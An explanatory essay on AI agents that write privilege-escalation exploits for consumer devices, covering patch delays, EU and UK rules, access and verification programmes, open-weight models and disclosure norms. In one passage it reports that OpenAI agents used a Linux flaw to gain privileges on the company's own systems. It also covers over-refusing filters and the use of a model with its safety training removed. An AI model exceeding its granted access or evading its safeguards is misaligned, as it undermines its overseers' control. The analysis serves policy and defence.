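An attacker still needs a foothold, but agents can also help gain one. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser into an exploit that escaped both the browser and operating system sandboxes.

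OpenAI's researchers warn that a limited account on an out-of-date system is now "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker, according to Help Net Security. Their results support this fairly well for desktop Linux. The claim is still too strong for Android, because Shehada and Qian's agent failed to trigger three-quarters of the flaws it tried from an ordinary app. But it did trigger 17, which is reason enough for owners not to rely on Android's defences to make up for missing updates.

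### Televisions, routers and devices without updates

No comparable measurement of patch delays appears to exist for televisions, routers or cameras. The old kernel on the television that Codex attacked and the outdated browser on hdbreaker's 2025 model suggest that the delays are much longer than on a Pixel.

Even defensive research can make devices that no longer get updates less safe. When someone fixes a flaw in newer products, the public fix shows attackers how to exploit the same flaw in older ones. If Linux developers accept all of OpenAI's patches, up-to-date computers will be safer, but attackers will have hundreds of new leads on abandoned devices.

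An old kernel offers some protection because it lacks the flaws that developers added later. The Samsung television's kernel, for example, is probably too old to contain Copy Fail, which entered Linux in 2017. But old kernels also lack newer mitigations, and their known flaws remain exploitable for as long as the device works.

On many cheap routers and cameras, attackers may not need privilege escalation, because the software that handles outside connections already runs as root. Anyone who breaks into it has full control of the device. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over huge numbers of cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords. Agents that can write kernel exploits add little to an attack that easy. They matter more on televisions and phones, where a sandbox separates the browser or an app from the rest of the system.

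The possible harm also differs by device. A television holds less private data than a phone, but it may have a microphone and logins for several services. A hacked router can interfere with the connections of every device in the home. Criminals can also use thousands of hacked routers together to flood a website with traffic, which harms people who never owned one.

### What the law requires of manufacturers

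The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act addresses many of these problems, but slowly. It became law in December 2024 and covers most products that connect to other devices or networks, including phones, televisions and routers. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must:

- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates free of charge;
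- support a product for at least five years, unless people can expect to use it for less time than that.

One of the act's duties has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty also covers products already on the market. The most serious violations of the act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

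Agents could make the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities much more demanding. A manufacturer can currently argue that nobody knows whether an old Linux flaw is exploitable on its phone, but that argument gets weaker when an agent can test this for a few hundred dollars. It is still unknown how strictly the authorities will apply the rule, and "without delay" sets no number of days, so a company might defend a delay of several months as time needed for testing.

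The UK's rules are older and weaker. Since 29 April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have banned default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess. This ban would have helped more against Mirai, which spread through default passwords, than against an agent with a kernel exploit. Manufacturers must also tell people how to report a security flaw and state the minimum period for which a product will get security updates. The law sets no minimum length for that period, so it helps buyers compare products but doesn't force a company to support a television for longer.

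Neither law requires a manufacturer to start updating a television it sold in 2020. Many of these sets will still be in use in 2027, so the devices that are easiest to attack will benefit least.

### Have criminals or governments used these exploits?

No public report appears to confirm that criminals or a government have used an AI-built privilege-escalation exploit on a consumer device. Two cases come close. Attackers have used Copy Fail, a bug that a researcher found with AI, but nobody has shown that they used an AI-built exploit or attacked consumer devices. Google's analysts also found a criminals' server with AI agents on it, but those agents were attacking websites.

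SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* reports that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to gain higher privileges on the company's own systems. CISA then added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and recommended that organisations fix it by 30 August. SecurityWeek knew of no other attacks using it at that time.

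The same flaw is one of the 17 that Shehada and Qian's agent exploited, and the agent's exploit for it worked on a Pixel 10. On 15 September, more than two weeks after CISA's recommended date, the Pixel firmware they examined still lacked the fix. A public warning may therefore not get a fix to phones quickly, though the delay doesn't show that anyone attacked a Pixel through the flaw.

Broader statistics don't show which side benefits more either. Enter.co reports figures from Google's threat analysts in which monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. It also reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI tools have "almost certainly" increased the discovery of zero-days. Both concern discovery, and many of the people who find flaws are defenders. The rise in disclosures could mean that attackers have more flaws to exploit,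 that defenders are working through a backlog, or both.

The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. Investigators can rarely tell who or what wrote an exploit, and phone owners have few ways to detect a kernel attack that leaves no visible trace. The strongest models are also only months old. But criminals can often steal money with a fake message or a malicious app that asks for permissions, so they may have little reason to spend even $1,279 on a kernel exploit.

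### Owners who unlock their own devices

Owners also use privilege escalation to get full control of their own devices, so that they can remove advertising, install other software or keep using a product after its manufacturer stops supporting it. Dark Navy's exploit for the Galaxy S26 could help owners do this.

These owners lose a way to get root access when a manufacturer fixes the flaw they rely on. Some may avoid updates to keep that access, which leaves their phones open to malicious apps that use the same flaw. An official way to unlock the device would let owners get control without relying on a flaw that attackers can also use. It could also help with abandoned devices, since volunteers can sometimes provide updates after the manufacturer stops.

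In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted software. The Librarian of Congress grants exceptions every three years. The current ones, which run until October 2027, let owners unlock phones, tablets, smart televisions and routers to run lawfully obtained software. The exceptions cover only the act of unlocking, so a person who may legally unlock a television could still break the law by distributing a tool designed to unlock it.

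The European Union has no general right to unlock a device and no equivalent list of exceptions. Its copyright rules require member states to protect technical locks. In a 2014 case about Nintendo consoles, its Court of Justice ruled that this protection must be proportionate and that courts should consider what people actually use an unlocking tool for. Whether unlocking a phone or television is legal therefore depends on the purpose and on national law.

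## Who should have access to the models and the exploits?

AI developers decide who may use their models for hacking, and researchers decide whether to publish the exploits they build. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the rules or end someone's access, but the model may help attack flaws nobody has found yet. A published exploit usually works on only one flaw and stops working once a device gets the fix, but its author can't withdraw it. An open-weight model carries both risks, because people can use it to attack new flaws and its developer can't recall it.

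### Who can use the models now?

In April 2026, Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic also promised $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

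Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, including hardware companies. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung was among the new members. The largest makers of phones and computers have therefore probably had access for months. A small router company would struggle to show that 100 million people depend on it.

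Anthropic has since moved from choosing partners to checking applicants. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, allows even individuals with a paid subscription to apply to use newer Mythos models for security work. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which the company says has two levels of access, Blue and Red.

| Access level | Who can apply | Main uses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
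| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks | Exploit development needs a higher level |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users |
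| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, studying malware, checking patches | Usually no reduction in refusals on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced test attacks, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Customers without approval can still ask the public models to review code and fix known problems. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic distinguished work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from work with legitimate uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Its filters blocked both by default, but verified users could apply to do the second kind.

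Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks at all levels, and both companies warn that approved users may have some requests refused. OpenAI allows tests only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Someone looking for flaws in their own television could meet that condition, but OpenAI also requires the work to be defensive, and removing advertisements might not count as defensive.

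#### The newest models

OpenAI announced in September that a group of testers would get access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies.

By the end of November, the second stage was only partly complete. Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they needed Red access itself. Individuals can't normally apply for Red, so independent researchers have no ordinary way to use the full abilities of either model.

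These restrictions mostly limit what a model agrees to do, because the public models already have much of the skill. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to find zero-days, build exploit chains and refuse fewer risky requests. Yet OpenAI found that Sol, with the lower refusals of Daybreak Blue, did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench's standard test. Anyone who could get around Sol's safeguards would therefore have a model that is very capable of developing exploits, without needing access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

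The US government also influences access. It helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access and, according to a notice on Anthropic's site, has issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The current verification programme covers later Mythos models.

### Should developers restrict access until defenders have patched?

Anthropic's original argument for Project Glasswing was that defenders needed a head start. A model that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system is most dangerous on the day of its release, when nobody has used it to fix those flaws. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of them before attackers have a similar tool.

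Willison supports this argument even though he was not one of the partners. He writes that giving trusted teams extra time to get ahead is "a reasonable trade-off". He recognises that calling a model too dangerous to release is an excellent way to generate publicity, but he thinks the evidence justifies the caution. He quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written security reports had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings.

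By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. The company said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. This was a good reason to wait, because releasing a model first and adding safeguards later gives attackers access when it is most useful to them.

The head start is less useful if the partners can't use it to deliver fixes. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, so the number of flaws found doesn't measure how much safer people are. A private list of unfixed flaws is also dangerous if someone steals it.

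Restricting access also lets a company with its own commercial interests choose which defenders get it. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. A company can have good safety reasons for limiting a product and still profit from doing so. The Glasswing criteria favour software that many people depend on, which makes sense for preventing disasters, but they could easily leave out a small supplier whose faulty driver ends up in several brands of television.

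This case is strongest for a short period before a model's release, when the partners can fix software quickly. It weakens with every month other defenders have to wait.

### Should developers verify users and allow legitimate work?

A phone maker might ask a model for an exploit to prove that a flaw is urgent, and a criminal might ask for the same exploit to steal data. Since the request doesn't reveal the purpose, supporters of verification want AI developers to consider who is asking and whether that person has permission to test the system.

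Cheng and colleagues argue that verification lets Anthropic block suspicious requests more aggressively "without cutting off defenders who are using Claude to secure their own software". Without verification, the company would have to apply the same filter to everyone, and a filter loose enough for defenders would also help attackers.

The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. Individuals who apply for Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own testing team needs much more for Red Team Access:

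- evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year;
- the name of the team, its leader and its approximate size;
- confirmation that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance;
- proof of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

Anthropic also requires controls against stolen accounts, including regular replacement of the keys that programs use to reach the model. Everyone in the programme must normally let the company keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic can therefore keep checking users after granting them access, and withdraw that access if they break the rules.

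But an identity check can't show what someone will do later. An approved employee could sell an exploit, and a criminal could take over an approved account. Data retention can help investigators afterwards, but by then the exploit may already be in use. Neither company's programme rules include the number of approved users who have misused their access, so it is hard to judge how well the checks work.

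Verification can also fail by blocking honest people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks. Two weeks is a long wait for someone trying to understand an ongoing attack, and high demand has made Red Team applications take even longer.

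Despite these problems, verifying users fits the evidence better than keeping a fixed list of partners, because the same skills are useful to many more defenders than a company could choose by hand. Verification also lets the company give different people access to different abilities. Most defenders need to find and fix flaws, while fewer need finished exploits.

### Should developers release the models widely?

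Limits on model use affect people who obey them more than people who don't. An honest researcher whose request is refused has to explain the project, prove their identity and wait, while a criminal can try a stolen account or an open-weight model. If the limits slow defenders down more than attackers, they could make devices less safe.

The best evidence for this argument comes from people the filters blocked. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code. The filter flagged the request as a possible violation and directed him to the verification form, which understandably "surprised" him.

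Cursor is a programming tool that offers other companies' models. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on its forum, one team complains that most of its requests to Opus 4.8 failed while the team was developing security software. Anthropic's application form sent the team back to Cursor, which had no application process yet and planned to offer one to large customers first. Anthropic now accepts applications through other companies' platforms, but the platform must supply an enrolment link.

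Both complaints show that a filter can block useful work and that the appeal process can fail, but neither is an argument for releasing every model without safeguards. They also don't show how often these problems occur, because people whose requests succeed have little reason to write about them.

#### The burden on independent researchers and small manufacturers

Independent researchers have found serious flaws in home devices that large companies missed or ignored. Under Anthropic's rules, such a researcher can get help confirming a flaw, including for a bug bounty, but can't get access for exploit development as an individual. A company like Calif could apply for that access, but someone like hdbreaker, working alone, could not. This restriction could leave some flaws unfixed, because a manufacturer may dismiss a flaw until someone demonstrates what an attacker could do with it.

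A small router company can also have trouble getting access to the model, since it may have no security certificate, bug bounty or testing team. It could hire a specialist firm, but that firm would need its own access and separate approval to use the model for customers. Anthropic has an easier route for small testing firms, but they still need a registration at least one year old and two certified testers.

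The company could still review its code with public models and apply for Defense Access to confirm the flaws it found. It would rarely need a complete exploit to correct a missing permission check. The limits therefore burden a small manufacturer less than they burden an independent researcher who has to convince a reluctant manufacturer.

#### What attackers would gain

Wide release would also remove obstacles for attackers. OpenAI's filters, for instance, kept GPT-5.5 from making any progress on ExploitGym. A determined attacker might have found a way around them, but many criminals prefer easy methods, so even imperfect safeguards can reduce the number of attacks.

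Supporters of wide release rightly argue that safeguards should not treat ordinary programming as a threat. But better filters and faster appeals would address that problem and help Helton without giving every user a model that can develop exploits. The case for wide release would be much stronger if attackers already had equally good open-weight models, because the limits would then affect mainly honest users.

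### How much time does restriction buy?

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview could appear between August and November 2026. In late May and early June, Anthropic had made the slightly more cautious forecast that models of this class would become widely available, or that many other developers would have them, within six to 12 months.

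These estimates are close to the six months that Linux fixes typically took to reach Pixel phones. Even if a defender found and fixed a Linux flaw on the first day, the fix might reach phones at about the same time as attackers got a similar model. A browser that updates every two weeks could benefit much more from the same head start. Restricting access can therefore give defenders useful time to protect browsers and well-maintained computers, less for phones, and almost none for devices without updates.

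GPT-5.6 Sol may also be a better comparison than the newest model, because it was in use by July and was good enough to build 17 Android exploits. If the same gap holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between about November 2026 and February 2027. This projection is rough because a general score on cyber tasks may not predict skill at exploiting kernels.

The published kernel results suggest that open-weight models may be further behind on this work. The two that Jang and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B, solved almost none of the KEX-bench tasks even with a proof of concept. The newer Kimi K3 got further with the Mac exploit but didn't reach root. These models ran in different harnesses from the best closed models, which may explain some of the difference.

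Open-weight models cost money to run, and the large ones need data-centre hardware, which limits who can run them at home. But a criminal can rent that hardware, and the model's developer can't review the requests or close the account. Once a good enough open-weight model exists, restricting other models mainly makes an attacker's work slower, more expensive and less convenient.

#### What small models can do

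*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) studies models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, to help security testers who can't send confidential data to an outside company. The agents tried to gain root on 12 Linux virtual machines, each with one deliberate weakness.

The agent started with a limited account and succeeded if it became root or found the correct root password within 40 rounds. On some machines, an ordinary user had permission to run, as root, a program that could start a root shell. On others, the root password was weak, reused or stored in a readable file. None of the tasks required a kernel exploit.

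The researchers added five aids to a simple harness, including instructions to reason before acting, a library of known methods, and a separate step in which the model analysed the last result. They also tested the models with a hint that pointed to the relevant part of the system, such as a warning that some programs might have unsafe permissions. Each model attempted every task three times, and the table counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

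| Model | No aids or hint | Hint only | Aids only | Aids and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (small) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (larger) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 5 | 8 | Not tested | Not tested |

A human tester in an earlier study solved nine of the tasks without hints and 11 with them. With both the aids and the hints, the small models matched GPT-4o with hints, a large improvement from changing only the harness and instructions. But three runs of 12 tasks is a small test, and counting the best of three makes an unreliable agent look better.

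The hints mattered because the models were poor at deciding where to look. Without a hint, no model searched files for passwords, although this is a standard check. Small models sometimes ignored a useful result already on the screen. The separate analysis step helped with this. When Llama 3.1 8B had hints, adding only this step raised the number of tasks it solved from two to six.

Probst and colleagues conclude that even small models can exploit vulnerabilities given enough time and coverage. Their experiment supports this for simple configuration mistakes, but not for the memory errors in a modern phone's kernel. Configuration mistakes still matter on consumer devices. For example, every program could access the Samsung television's driver, although exploiting it also required understanding kernel memory.

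The study also shows that safeguards on open-weight models can be bypassed. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused some requests, so the researchers used a version from which someone had already removed the safety training. An attacker could do the same. Most of the models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones of the same size would probably do better.

Defenders can exploit the small models' weaknesses too. Probst and colleagues suggest planting misleading files and fake programs that look vulnerable, because an agent that tends to repeat itself may waste time on them. The researchers haven't measured how well this works against small models. Fixing a bad permission would still protect the device more reliably than adding a decoy.

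#### How did the Android researchers get a willing model?

Shehada and Qian describe GPT-5.6 Sol as an off-the-shelf model. They openly told it to build root exploits, and they don't list refusals among the reasons runs failed.

They also don't say whether they used an ordinary account or one with Daybreak access, which matters for judging the restrictions. If they used an ordinary account, OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop a long and openly stated attempt to write phone exploits. If they had Daybreak access, the programme served two legitimate researchers as intended, and a criminal without that access might have been refused much more often.

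The experiment therefore proves that a commercially available model had the necessary ability, but not that any paying customer could have used that ability. Repeating a few of the runs from an ordinary account would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

### When should researchers publish an exploit?

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it. The two sides agree on a publication date, which gives the manufacturer time to prepare an update. A deadline prevents the manufacturer from keeping the flaw secret forever. Researchers may publish a description when the fix is released but hold back the exploit until more people have updated.

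Sharing an exploit gives defenders a reliable way to test a fix and lets outsiders check a researcher's claims, but it also saves attackers much of the work. Whether to share it should depend on whether a fix exists, how many devices have the fix, and how hard it would be for someone else to build the exploit.

#### The television and the Mac

Calif handled its two best-known exploits very differently. Phan published working code for the television exploit and did not mention reporting it to Samsung. Calif told Apple about the Mac exploit first and kept the details private until Apple fixed the flaws.

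The decision to delay publishing details of the Mac flaws is easy to defend. The flaws affected current computers, and Apple could send their owners a fix, which it released 87 days after Calif had a working exploit. Publishing the details earlier would have exposed people who could do little to protect themselves.

Secrecy had a cost, though, because outsiders couldn't examine the exploit. The television code gives other specialists something they can inspect and test.

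The television may also deserve different treatment. It was an old model, and if Samsung had already fixed the flaw, as an anonymous reader claimed, publication endangered only sets without the update.

But nobody has confirmed that fix, and an attacker who already had a browser exploit could have used the published code to complete the attack. Calif could have told Samsung first and published an account of Codex's decisions without the finished program. That account would have kept most of what was useful to readers interested in AI, and the company would have lost little.

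#### Publishing a benchmark

KEX-bench is less risky because the flaws it uses were already public and had fixes. Jang and colleagues released their instructions, test environments and verifiers, but their tasks stop short of full privilege escalation. They left out the Windows system files because Microsoft's licence doesn't allow redistribution, but users with a licence can build those parts themselves.

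The release lets outsiders repeat the tests and check developers' claims about new models. It could also help someone improve an attack agent, because the verifiers check whether the agent has gained real control or only caused a crash. A developer could use those results to train an open-weight model, and the original researchers couldn't prevent it.

Knowing that a flaw has been patched in Linux is also less reassuring for phones and televisions, which may still lack old fixes. The benefit still probably outweighs the added risk here, because attackers could already study the flaws, many of which had public exploits. The case would be much weaker for a benchmark that used unfixed flaws or supplied complete attacks for common phones.

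Anthropic also restricts some releases more than others. A public benchmark can support research without including the best tools for finding new flaws. Cheng and colleagues published the harness and data for SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency), but Anthropic gives the tools it developed for Glasswing partners only to trusted security teams that ask for them.

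### Do the usual deadlines still make sense?

Manufacturers commonly have 90 days to fix a flaw, a deadline that Google's Project Zero helped to establish. Project Zero later added 30 days for people to install the fix before it publishes the technical details. This delay is based on the assumption that attackers need time, or the researcher's details, to build an exploit.

Agents weaken that assumption, because Shehada and Qian's successful runs typically took less than a day. Holding back a human-written exploit for 30 days still stops people from copying it, but it may not stop an attacker with a capable agent from building another on the first day.

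For Android, the 90-day disclosure deadline often covers the Linux fix but not the phone update. Linux developers may fix a flaw well within 90 days, but the Pixels usually got the update later than that. A researcher could follow the usual rules with the Linux developers and still publish an exploit long before phone owners had the fix.

GhostLock is one of the 17 flaws in the Android study. Someone published an explanation of how to exploit it on Android devices 62 days before the fix reached Pixel firmware. In July, two other flaws were publicly known to be relevant to mobile devices, but the Pixels that Shehada and Qian examined still lacked the fixes in mid-September.

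A shorter disclosure deadline might make manufacturers work faster, but it would also put exploits online while more devices were vulnerable. A longer one would leave owners uninformed while attackers searched for the same flaw with their own agents. Neither would solve the main problem, which is that the fix and the exploit can become public before the device update.

Researchers could tell phone makers about a flaw as soon as they report it to Linux developers, publish a clear warning with the fix, and release working exploit code only after the main affected devices have updates. Manufacturers could get the code privately before then to test their patches. This approach would require more coordination, and every extra company that receives the code increases the chance of a leak.

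Shehada and Qian suggest that Google could also run an agent on private bug reports to see which flaws threaten Android, then prepare temporary defences before a public patch reveals those flaws. An emergency restriction on the faulty part of the kernel might protect phones while the full update goes through testing, though it could also break apps that depend on that part.

Waiting for a fix makes no sense if a television will never get another update. The researcher can still warn owners to disconnect the set from the internet or stop using its browser, without publishing a finished exploit. If owners need root access to install a safer replacement for the manufacturer's software, releasing the exploit may do more good than harm, but the researcher should first check that the replacement exists and works.
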